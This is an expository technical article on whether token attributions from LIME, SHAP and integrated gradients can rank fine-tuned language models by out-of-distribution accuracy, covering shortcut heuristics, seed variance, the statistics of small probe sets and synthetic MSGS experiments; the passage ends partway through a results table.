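# Predicting out-of-distribution generalisation of fine-tuned models from their explanations

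## Shortcut heuristics, token attributions and the problem of choosing a model

Developers usually train a language model for a specific task in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text gives it general abilities. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Developers normally test the fine-tuned model on held-out examples from the same dataset, but that score is a poor guide to how well the model will do on text from other sources. Some researchers therefore examine which words of an input drive a model's predictions, and use these explanations to try to predict which models will still perform well on new data.

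*Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2023) considers a developer who has several fine-tuned models with similar accuracy on familiar data and wants to choose one for a new domain. Labelling a large test set from that domain would be burdensome, so the developer labels only ten examples. The obvious way to choose is to run every model on those ten and keep the most accurate.

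But ten examples are too few to compare models reliably by accuracy. Suppose one model would get 80% of the new domain right and another 70%, with independent errors. The better model would score higher on about 60% of ten-example samples, tie on about 18%, and score lower on about 22%. Singhal and colleagues therefore also looked at which words in the ten examples each model's answers depended on.

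In-distribution data come from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from the fine-tuning data systematically, for instance in genre or sentence structure. An example is not OOD merely because it is new to the model, since held-out in-distribution examples are also new to it.

### A rule that usually works

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, or textual entailment. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis. Singhal and colleagues illustrate the trouble with this pair:

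- Premise: "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor."
- Hypothesis: "The manager knew the athlete."

The hypothesis does not follow from the premise. The manager knew that the athlete had mentioned the actor, but may never have met the athlete. However, the hypothesis is identical to the first five words of the premise, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise will get this pair wrong.

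McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, named that rule the subsequence heuristic. It is a shortcut heuristic, meaning a simple rule that gives the right label on most in-distribution examples but fails on the OOD examples of interest. In the training set of MNLI, a large and widely used entailment dataset, they found 1,274 examples that support the subsequence heuristic and 72 that contradict it, so the rule is right about 95% of the time where it applies. A broader rule, the lexical overlap heuristic, predicts entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise in any order. It has 2,158 supporting examples and 261 contradicting ones. Even those 261 may do little to stop a model from learning the heuristic, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model can fit those 133 by learning a second shortcut about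 negation while keeping the first.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set, HANS, from sentence templates to separate the heuristics from real inference. It covers the two heuristics above and a third, the constituent heuristic, that a premise entails every complete phrase or clause in its parse tree. Each heuristic has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 examples per template. One template produces sentences of the manager-and-athlete type. For templates of that sort, the researchers used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction, so unfamiliarity with a verb that takes a clause is unlikely to explain a model's failure. They tested four models, including BERT, a pretrained Transformer that was then state of the art on MNLI. All four did well on the MNLI test set and nearly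 always answered correctly on HANS where the heuristics give the right label. Where the heuristics give the wrong label, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while chance is 50%.

They concluded only that the models behaved consistently with the heuristics. Heuristic reliance, the extent to which a shortcut heuristic actually produces a model's predictions, is a stronger notion, and answers alone show it only indirectly. For the HANS pair "Happy professors mentioned the lawyer" and "Professors mentioned the lawyer", a model that handles adjectives properly answers "entailment", but so does one that merely matches strings of words. Conversely, a model could get the manager pair wrong because it misparses clauses after "knew", even if it has no general habit of matching subsequences. Thousands of controlled examples can distinguish these possibilities to some extent, but ten often cannot.

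### A hundred runs of one model

All this would matter less if models with the same in-distribution score tended to learn the same thing. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, each time starting from the same pretrained weights and making three passes through the data. Only the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples varied. They then tested each model on the MNLI development set, which was not used in training, and on HANS.

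| Test examples | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, lexical overlap heuristic wrong | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – prepositional phrase in the premise | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| – passive premise | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| HANS, subsequence heuristic wrong | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| – manager-and-athlete type | 0% | 5% | 2% |
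| HANS, constituent heuristic wrong | 3% | 24% | 13% |

On MNLI, any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, and on 72% of the development set either all 100 runs were right or all 100 were wrong. On some HANS cases, accuracy varied widely between runs. It ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on subject-object swap, one of the simplest cases, which tests whether a model correctly labels "the doctor visited the lawyer" as not implying "the lawyer visited the doctor".

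The spread was also uneven, with nearly all of it in the lexical overlap cases. Even among those, every run failed on the passives. The manager-and-athlete construction is another case where all the runs did badly, scoring 0% to 5%. It illustrates a shortcut clearly, but a probe made up of such sentences would hardly have distinguished between these 100 models.

It is less certain why the runs diverge. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested that many local minima (settings of the weights that no small change improves) fit the training data about equally well, so chance decides which one a run reaches. Later work on the same 100 models is consistent with this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that uses syntax on the lexical overlap cases and another that uses something close to a bag-of-words strategy, which largely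 ignores word order. It also reports a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape (the training error as a function of the weights). The difference in HANS scores therefore seems to reflect a difference in what the models compute, and not just luck on a hard test.

Because all 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights, McCoy, Min and Linzen guessed that repeating the pretraining as well would widen the spread. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, have since varied the pretraining at small scale. They pretrained 278 six-layer Transformers, identical except for the random seed, on synthetic statements about 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned each one to compute angles between lines that join pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the cities came either all from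 the Americas or all from the rest of the world. The OOD test mixed the two groups. Each model's best OOD accuracy during fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 across the models, while the median in-distribution accuracy was 0.89, and models that never generalised fitted the task as well as those that did. The two accuracies were correlated (r = 0.51), but most models were so close to the maximum in-distribution accuracy that this score did little to identify the models that generalised well. The task is artificial and the models are tiny, so the exact range should not be assumed to hold for full-size language models.

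Candidate models often score nearly the same on familiar data, but not always. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that accuracy on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, had a variance of 12.83 across five seeds, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. Where differences of that size are real, in-distribution accuracy can rule out some candidates. Smaller differences can be mostly noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT on a paraphrase task, in which the top 15% of runs by validation score beat the average on the test set by only 0.09%. A developer who picks the model with the best score on held-out familiar data may therefore be picking almost at random, even for performance on familiar data.

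### What a token attribution is

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token attribution is a score for how much an input token contributed to a model's prediction. The score is positive if the token raised the output being explained and negative if it lowered it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record, in which "sneeze" and "headache" count in favour of the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it.

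The sign of a score can't be interpreted without knowing which output the scores explain. If they explain the probability of entailment, one would expect large positive scores on the copied words of the manager pair from a model that matches subsequences. The same scores would suggest the opposite if they explained the probability of non-entailment. Singhal and colleagues define attributions relative to the label that the model predicts, so when two models predict different labels, their scores explain different outputs and the signs can't be compared directly.

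They used three attribution methods, all of which work on a model after training and leave its weights alone.

**LIME** comes from Ribeiro and colleagues. It makes many damaged copies of the input by deleting random words, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Copies that stay close to the original get more weight. In symbols, LIME looks for a linear function $g$ that makes

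$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

small. Here $f(z)$ is the model's output on a damaged copy $z$, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words remain, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks with the distance from the original input $x$. The coefficient of each word in $g$ is its attribution. To keep the explanation readable, the original version allows only a limited number of words to have a non-zero coefficient.

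LIME approximates the model's behaviour near one input. If that behaviour is strongly non-linear even there, no set of word weights describes it well, although the size of the fitting error can help detect this.

Ribeiro and colleagues already intended explanations to help people choose between models. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the "Atheism" class. In their experiments, people without expertise in machine learning could use such explanations to pick which of two classifiers generalised better. Singhal and colleagues replaced this human judgement with a formula that ranks models by their attributions.

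**SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players. Here the tokens are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The score of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

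where $F$ is the set of all tokens, $S$ runs over the subsets that leave out token $i$, and $f(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change that token $i$ makes when it joins $S$. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over every order in which the tokens could be added.

Two tokens have only two possible orders. Suppose a model outputs the probability that a review is favourable, and gives 0.5 when neither "not" nor "good" is present, 0.9 for "good" alone, 0.4 for "not" alone and 0.2 for "not good".

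- "good" adds 0.4 if it comes first and −0.2 if it comes after "not". Its score is (0.4 − 0.2)/2 = 0.1.
- "not" adds −0.1 if it comes first and −0.7 if it comes after "good". Its score is (−0.1 − 0.7)/2 = −0.4.

The scores sum to −0.3, exactly the change from the starting value of 0.5 to the final output of 0.2. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with this property and two others. The first is that absent features score zero. The second, consistency, is that a token's score does not fall if the model changes so that the token's contribution grows or stays the same whichever other tokens are present. A single score can still hide a token's effect in context, as "good" gets a slightly positive score although it lowered the output in the phrase the model actually read.

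Exact computation is rarely practical. The manager pair has only 13 words but already has 8,192 subsets, and a real paragraph has far more. Most models also cannot process an input with words simply missing. Lundberg and Lee define $f(S)$ as the expected output given the tokens in $S$, but estimating it usually means assuming that the tokens are independent, and words in a sentence are not. Their general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, estimates the scores by a weighted linear regression on damaged inputs. It is closely related to LIME, with the weights chosen so that the regression recovers Shapley values.

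**Integrated gradients**, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses the model's gradients, the rates at which the output changes with small changes in the input. A plain gradient can mislead because the output may have levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on, so at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero even though $x$ accounts for the whole rise. Their remedy is to start from a neutral input $x'$, the baseline, and add up the gradients along the straight line to the real input $x$:

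$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

There is no halfway point between two words, so for text the line runs through the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Each $x_i$ is one coordinate of an embedding, and a token's score is normally the sum over its coordinates. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

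Each score measures an effect relative to the baseline, so changing the baseline can change the attributions even if the model stays the same. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros for text. Singhal and colleagues note that a common choice is the mask token, the placeholder for hidden words during the pretraining of models like BERT.

The methods can also disagree when their attributions are computed exactly. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baselines of zero and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, which sets the output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". They also point out that when an attribution looks strange, it is hard to tell whether the problem is in the model or the attribution method.

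Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued for a graded notion because it may be that no explanation can realistically meet a yes-or-no standard. For the developer with ten examples, a high attribution on "The manager knew the athlete" is evidence that the model uses the subsequence heuristic only to the extent that the attribution is faithful.

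## How attributions are turned into a ranking of models

Singhal and colleagues reduce each model's attributions to a single number and rank the models by that number. The procedure has four steps.

1. Name a shortcut heuristic that some of the models may follow. For the manager-and-athlete pair, this is the subsequence heuristic.
2. Choose a factor. This is a function $f$ that takes the tokens of one example and their attributions and returns one number, which should be higher the more closely the model followed the heuristic. For the subsequence heuristic, $f$ can add up the attributions on the words that the premise and the hypothesis share.
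3. Run every model on the probe set (the few labelled OOD examples, ten in the main experiments), compute the attributions for each prediction, and average the factor over the examples.
4. Rank the models by this average, with the highest value last.

In symbols, let $\phi(x_j, M_i(x_j))$ be the list of attributions for model $M_i$'s prediction on example $x_j$, and let $t$ be the number of examples in the probe set. The model's overall score is

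$$F(i) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} f\bigl(x_j,\ \phi(x_j, M_i(x_j))\bigr).$$

With $s(M_i)$ for the model's accuracy on the full OOD test set, the ranking rule is

$$F(i) > F(k) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{predict } s(M_i) < s(M_k).$$

Singhal and colleagues illustrate the rule with the manager-and-athlete pair and three models that have similar accuracy on MNLI. The attributions on the shared words add up to 0.31 for M1, 0.253 for M2 and −0.04 for M3, so the rule ranks M3 first, M2 second and M1 last. Ranking the models by accuracy on the subsequence cases of HANS gives the same order. Only M3 answers this pair correctly, so accuracy on the pair doesn't distinguish M1 from M2. Their attribution totals differ, but only by 0.057, and one example isn't enough to tell whether such a small gap would persist on others.

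M3's negative value can't be compared directly with the values for M1 and M2, because M3 predicted non-entailment and its scores explain that label instead of entailment. If the scores explain probabilities and there are only two labels, −0.04 towards non-entailment is the same as +0.04 towards entailment. This correction leaves the order of the three models unchanged, but it could change the order in other cases. For example, the shared words in a fourth model might contribute 0.40 towards entailment while other words contribute slightly more towards non-entailment. That model would predict non-entailment, get a factor value of −0.40 and rank as the least reliant of the four on the shared words, although those words affected its output more than any other model's.

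### Four premises

The step from attributions to accuracy rests on four premises:

1. The developer knows which shortcut heuristic separates the models.
2. Each model's attributions reflect how much it uses that heuristic.
3. A given factor value means the same thing for every model.
4. The more a model relies on the heuristic, the lower its accuracy on the new data.

Knowing the heuristic is a demanding condition. Researchers could build HANS because they already knew which shortcuts to look for, but a developer in a new domain may have no such guide. The developer also can't check whether a factor ranks the models correctly, because that would require their true ranking. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty. They also tried general factors not tied to a particular heuristic, such as the total attribution on the premise minus the total on the hypothesis. For such factors,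 it is unclear in advance whether a high value indicates better or worse generalisation.

The experiments compare the final ranking with the true one and don't separately test whether the attributions reflect use of the heuristic. A wrong ranking could therefore come from unfaithful attributions or from the failure of any other premise. A correct ranking doesn't show that all four premises hold, since a factor may reflect some other difference between the models that correlates with accuracy.

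The ranking of models can depend on whether one compares their raw attributions or normalises them first. SHAP scores add up to the total change in the output, so a more confident model has more attribution to distribute among the words. Suppose that two models both start from a probability of 0.5 for entailment. Model A ends at 0.95, and the shared words account for 0.27 of its rise of 0.45. Model B ends at 0.70, and the shared words account for 0.18 of its rise of 0.20. Model A relies more on the shared words if reliance is the sum of their scores (0.27 against 0.18), but model B does if it is their share of the total (90% against 60%). Both definitions are reasonable. Singhal and colleagues list as a limitation that their factors depend on how one normalises explanations across examples. Models are probably harder to compare when they have different architectures or split words into different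 tokens.

The link between reliance and accuracy depends on how often the heuristic is wrong in the new data. HANS is balanced, so a model that always follows the heuristics still gets 50% right. In a domain where copied subsequences nearly always followed from the premise, the model that relied on them most might well be the most accurate. Models can also fail for unrelated reasons. A model that ignored the overlap between the sentences but misread most of them would have a low factor value and low accuracy.

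### Simpler ways to rank the models

Singhal and colleagues compare the factors with three baselines that need no attributions. The main one is probe accuracy, the share of the probe set that a model gets right. The other two are confidence, which is the average probability the model gives to its predicted label, and the average probability it gives to the true label.

The baselines can disagree even on one example. If two models wrongly answer "entailment" on the manager pair, one with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.6, probe accuracy scores both zero. A rule that favours confident models would rank the first higher, even though it is further from the truth. The probability of the true label is 0.1 for the first model and 0.4 for the second, so ranking by that measure favours the second. This doesn't guarantee that the second model is right more often elsewhere.

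Probe accuracy has an advantage here that it might lack on other data. Singhal and colleagues point out that most of their OOD datasets consist of examples designed to mislead a model that follows the heuristic. A wrong answer on such an example is a sign that the model follows the heuristic, so accuracy and the factor measure much the same thing.

The two methods differ, however, in what they need from the developer. The formula for $F(i)$ contains no labels, so a developer who has chosen a heuristic and has reason to think it fails in the new domain could average over hundreds of unlabelled examples, which would take some computing time. Singhal and colleagues gave both methods the same small samples, which makes the comparison clean but doesn't use this advantage. More examples would only reduce the sampling noise in $F$. They would not correct a factor that measures the wrong thing.

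### Pairwise accuracy and ranking accuracy

A single probe set of ten examples might favour one method by luck, so Singhal and colleagues simulated many. They drew 200 to 600 examples from each OOD dataset and computed every model's attributions on all of them. They then drew 400 to 500 probe sets of ten from this pool, with replacement, and only had to recompute the averages for each set. Sets of five and twenty gave similar results.

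On each probe set, a method succeeds on a pair of models if it puts them in the same order as their accuracy on the full OOD set. Pairwise accuracy is the share of the $B$ probe sets on which it succeeds:

$$A_{ik} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{models } i \text{ and } k \text{ in the right order on probe set } b\bigr].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Ranking accuracy, which Singhal and colleagues call few-shot accuracy, is the average over all pairs in a group of $m$ models:

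$$R = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<k} A_{ik}.$$

Random guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of about 50%, so an accuracy near 0% means that the method consistently distinguishes the two models but ranks them in the wrong order.

The full OOD set is a sample, so the correct order of models with similar accuracy can be uncertain. Most of the sets have 10,000 examples, but the paraphrase set has only 677. At that size, a measured accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

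### How far ten examples can separate two models

The binomial distribution shows how well probe accuracy can do. Assume that the examples are independent draws from the new domain and that the two models make their mistakes independently of each other. If model A is right with probability $p_A$, the number of examples it gets right out of ten, $K_A$, follows

$$P(K_A = k) = \binom{10}{k}\, p_A^{\,k}\,(1-p_A)^{10-k},$$

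and likewise for model B. The chance that A scores higher is

$$P(K_A > K_B) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} P(K_A = k)\,P(K_B < k).$$

Suppose two models with true accuracies of 98% and 95% are scored on probe sets of ten examples. The better model gets all ten right with probability $0.98^{10} = 0.82$ and the other with probability $0.95^{10} = 0.60$, so both have perfect scores on 49% of probe sets. Including ties at lower scores, they tie 54% of the time. The better model scores higher 34% of the time and lower 11% of the time.

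| True accuracies | Right order | Tie | Wrong order | Success with ties split evenly | The same, if the better model gets everything right that the other does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% and 98% | 34% | 54% | 11% | 61% | 63% |
| 70% and 80% | 60% | 18% | 22% | 69% | 83% |
| 50% and 90% | 97% | 2% | 1% | 98% | over 99% |

Probe accuracy is thus close to perfect for models that are far apart and only slightly better than chance for two very good models. In the second case, it depends heavily on how ties are treated. On the 95% and 98% pair, a method would score 34% if it counted every tie as a failure and 61% if it broke ties at random. Singhal and colleagues report 58% for one such pair, which suggests that ties were counted as correct roughly half the time. Under the same assumptions, and using a normal approximation, a developer would need about 200 labelled examples to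 rank the 95% and 98% models correctly 95% of the time.

The assumption that the models err independently is doubtful, because some examples are harder than others for every model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that when two models answer the same questions, the variance of the difference between their average scores falls by twice the covariance of the scores, divided by the number of questions. He expects scores to be positively correlated even for unrelated models. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, where the better model is right wherever the worse one is. The 98% and 95% models then differ on only 3% of examples, and a probe set has a $0.97^{10} = 0.74$ chance of containing none of these. The wrong orders disappear, but most become ties, so success rises only from 61% to 63%. Success rises much more for the 70% and 80% pair, where ties are less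 common.

Independence between examples is a fair assumption for the simulated probe sets, which are drawn at random from a large pool. It is less safe when a developer writes the examples by hand, as Singhal and colleagues envisage, because ten hand-written sentences may well be variations on two or three patterns. Ignoring such grouping can make the standard error too small. For a reading-comprehension test in which many questions share a passage, Miller reports a standard error about three times as large when the grouping is taken into account.

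A developer with only ten examples also can't learn much about this uncertainty by resampling them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often various intervals contained the true accuracy. Intervals based on the normal approximation and on the bootstrap (repeated sampling from the observed answers) were both too narrow on small tests. The problem is clearest with a perfect score, when both intervals shrink to a single point at 100% because all the observed answers are the same. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 72% to 100% for ten right answers out of ten.

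### What the resampling leaves fixed

Singhal and colleagues drew new sets of ten examples hundreds of times but kept the same models throughout. Their ranking accuracy therefore estimates how well a method would rank these particular models using another ten examples from the same source. A developer needs to know how well the method would rank different models, and drawing more sets of examples would not measure this.

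A typical group in these experiments has only five models, which form ten pairs, and each model appears in four of them. If one model's factor value is too high for a reason unrelated to the heuristic, up to four pairs can be ranked wrongly. The pairs also constrain each other, since a method that ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C.

A factor can rank models well by chance. Suppose that a factor is unrelated to accuracy but gives each model a stable value, so that it produces the same order on every probe set. Five models have 120 possible orders, and five of these get at most one of the ten pairs wrong. The factor would therefore reach a ranking accuracy of 90% or more about 4% of the time, compared with about 1% if the pairs were independent coin tosses. With three models, such a factor would get all three pairs right one time in six. The chance that at least one factor does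 well by luck also grows with the number of factors that the researchers try.

The models in a group are also not independent draws from the models a developer might have. Singhal and colleagues made most of them by inoculation, adding small amounts of OOD data during fine-tuning to vary their OOD accuracy. Several models in a group therefore share a pretrained starting point and differ mainly in how much of this data they received and in what form. A factor that orders them correctly may be tracking the effects of that one treatment.

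Other research on language models suggests that keeping the models fixed can make results look considerably more certain than they are. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 pretraining runs for each. One continued pretraining existing models on text with swapped pronouns, and the other trained new models on such text from the start. The second appeared to leave less bias. Resampling only the test examples gave a p-value of 0.053 for this difference, close to the conventional threshold of 0.05. Resampling the training runs as well raised it to 0.132.

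A closer parallel comes from automatic metrics for text summaries. There too, a cheap score ranks a group of systems, and researchers check the ranking against a more expensive one, in this case from human judges. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, split both the systems and the input documents into halves. They computed a 95% confidence interval for one metric's correlation with human judgement on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other. Over 1,000 repetitions in each setting, they found:

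| What they resampled | How often the 95% interval held on new systems and documents |
| --- | --- |
| Documents only | 58–73% |
| Systems only | 72–81% |
| Both | 82–98% |

Deutsch and colleagues got the worst confidence intervals when they resampled only the documents, which is like drawing new probe sets for the same models. They infer that the systems contributed more of the variation than the documents did.

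Their results also show how wide an interval can be when it doesn't understate the uncertainty. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which without ties is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus one, so a ranking accuracy of 90% corresponds to $\tau = 0.8$. One of the metrics they tested was ROUGE-2, a common metric that counts the word pairs a summary shares with a reference text. On a dataset with 16 systems and 100 documents, its interval implied that it orders between 9% and 54% of pairs wrongly. These widths don't carry over directly to attribution factors, because summarisation is a different task, but 16 systems give 120 pairs, while five models give only 10.

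Ranking accuracy also depends on how much the models in a group differ in accuracy. Singhal and colleagues deliberately included both near and far pairs. By the binomial calculation, probe accuracy would correctly order a far pair, such as 50% and 90%, about 98% of the time, and a near pair, such as 95% and 98%, about 61% of the time. Adding a very weak model to a group would therefore raise the average without making the method any better at telling the good models apart. A developer choosing among several strong candidates would learn more from the pairwise accuracies of the near pairs.

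## A synthetic test: the word "the" against a grammatical feature

Singhal and colleagues first tried their method on artificial sentences, for which both the shortcut and the correct rule are known exactly. The sentences come from the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the set to test which of two rules a pretrained model adopts when both fit the fine-tuning data equally well.

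The model has to label each sentence 1 or 0. The correct label depends on a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". In the training sentences, the label also matches a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". In the test sentences, the two features always disagree:

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
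| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no | 1 |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes | 0 |

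Each of these sentences has exactly one verb in "-ing", so looking for that ending doesn't help. A model has to identify the main verb. Looking for "the" is easier and works just as well in training, but gives the wrong answer on every test sentence.

Test accuracy therefore runs from 0% for a model that relies entirely on "the" to 100% for one that relies entirely on the grammar. Accuracies in the middle are harder to interpret. A model that answers 1 only when both features are present and a model that answers 1 when at least one is present both fit the training data perfectly. On the test sentences, the first always answers 0 and the second always answers 1, so each scores 50%. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these models from one that follows "the" on half of the test sentences and the grammar on the other half.

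Warstadt and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations of a low score. The training and test sentences come from different templates, and "the" appears in different positions. For tasks about irregular verbs or adjectives, the test sentences use different verbs or adjectives from the training sentences, so memorising a list of words doesn't help. They also ran control tasks in which a single feature determined the label, and RoBERTa-base, a BERT-type model with improved pretraining, could learn each feature. If it fails when the features conflict, it probably learned to use "the" even though it can recognise the grammar.

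Which feature a model prefers depends on the pair being compared. Warstadt and colleagues compared RoBERTa-base, which had seen roughly 30 billion words in pretraining, with twelve versions they pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words. Only RoBERTa-base usually preferred the linguistic feature to "the" without any further help. Results are more mixed in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. It uses a scale from −1 (the model always follows the surface feature) to 1 (it always follows the linguistic one). RoBERTa-base scored −0.95 when "the" competed with the form of the main verb, and 0.36 when it competed with the presence of an adjective. Llama 2, a much larger model from 2023, scored −0.77 and −0.19, so it favoured "the" in both cases despite having seen trillions of words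 in pretraining.

### Six models from one starting point

Singhal and colleagues used three of the twenty MSGS tasks. The surface feature in all three was the word "the". The linguistic feature was an irregular past verb ("slept" rather than a present-tense verb like "meow"), a main verb in "-ing", or an adjective ("Lincoln was tall" rather than "Lincoln was president").

To get models with different OOD accuracy, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base several times on each task and varied the training data by inoculation. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, had introduced this technique as a diagnosis. If a model fails a difficult test but passes after training on a few examples of the same kind, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails, the problem is more likely in the model. Warstadt and colleagues used inoculation to measure how firmly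 a model prefers a surface feature: they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones in which the features conflict and the label follows the grammar. Singhal and colleagues also added conflicting sentences whose label follows "the", which pushes the model towards the shortcut. Their appendix gives these accuracies on the full test sets:

| Conflicting sentences in the training data | Irregular past | Main verb in "-ing" | Adjective |
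| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 12% | 51% |
| 2% labelled by grammar | 98% | 99% | 99.2% |
| 2% by grammar, 1% by "the" | 68% | 80% | 73% |
| 2% by grammar, 2% by "the" | 49% | 53.7% | 56% |
| 1% by grammar, 2% by "the" | 57% | 33% | 32% |
| 2% labelled by "the" | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Small changes to the training data had large effects on accuracy. On the "-ing" task, accuracy rose from 12% to 99% when 2% of the training sentences were labelled by grammar. On the irregular-past task, it fell from 95% to zero when 2% were labelled by "the".

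The models with mixed inoculation were trained on sentences of the same kind with opposite labels, so no rule based on the two features could fit all their training data. Their accuracy roughly follows the share of conflicting sentences labelled by grammar. It was 68% to 80% where that share was two thirds, 49% to 56% where it was half, and 32% to 57% where it was one third. On the irregular-past task, mixed inoculation lowered accuracy from 95% to 68% even though most of the added sentences were labelled by grammar. These models may not closely resemble a developer's candidate models, which would rarely have been trained on deliberately contradictory labels.

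The appendix lists six models per task, while the main text mentions five. The rankings thus involve either fifteen or ten pairs of models.

### A factor for neglect of the grammar

For each sentence, the factor is

$$f(x, \phi) = -\sum_{i=m-2}^{m+2} \phi(x_i),$$

where $m$ is the position of the critical word, such as the irregular verb, and $\phi(x_i)$ is the attribution of the token at position $i$. The sum covers five tokens because the effect of a word can depend on its neighbours. In the first test sentence above, if each word is one token, the window is "school were impressing some children". The minus sign makes the factor high when these words contribute little to the prediction, and the ranking rule then predicts low OOD accuracy.

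The factor measures neglect of the right feature and only indirectly measures use of "the". A model that ignored both features and guessed would also have a high value, although it would score about 50% on the test rather than 0%. Neglect is a reasonable stand-in here because the training data were built so that only two features predict the label, so a model that fits the data while ignoring the verb is probably using "the". On natural text, the model could usually be using many other features.

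Measuring the use of "the" directly is also hard in practice, because half of the test sentences don't contain the word and attribution methods score only the tokens that are present. If a model answers 0 because "the" is missing, the method can't attribute that answer to "the".

A similar difficulty affects the factor itself, because half of the test sentences lack the linguistic feature and Singhal and colleagues don't specify which word counts as critical in these. In the last sentence of the first table, it could be the main verb, "impressed", or the only verb in "-ing", "building". The window around "impressed" just misses "the", but the window around "building" includes it. If "building" is the critical word, heavy reliance on "the" would lower the factor on that sentence and make the model look better.

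### Small average gains

The table gives the ranking accuracy for probe sets of ten sentences. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over probe accuracy (p < 0.05).

| Method | Irregular past | Main verb in "-ing" | Adjective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe accuracy | 90.9% | 94.5% | 89.9% |
| Average probability of the true label | 90.1% | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| Confidence | 50.9% | 58.0% | 50.5% |
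| Factor with LIME | 92.8%* | 94.9% | 93.5%* |
| Factor with SHAP | 90.6% | 94.0% | 92.1% |
| Factor with integrated gradients | 89.2% | 92.1% | 87.4% |

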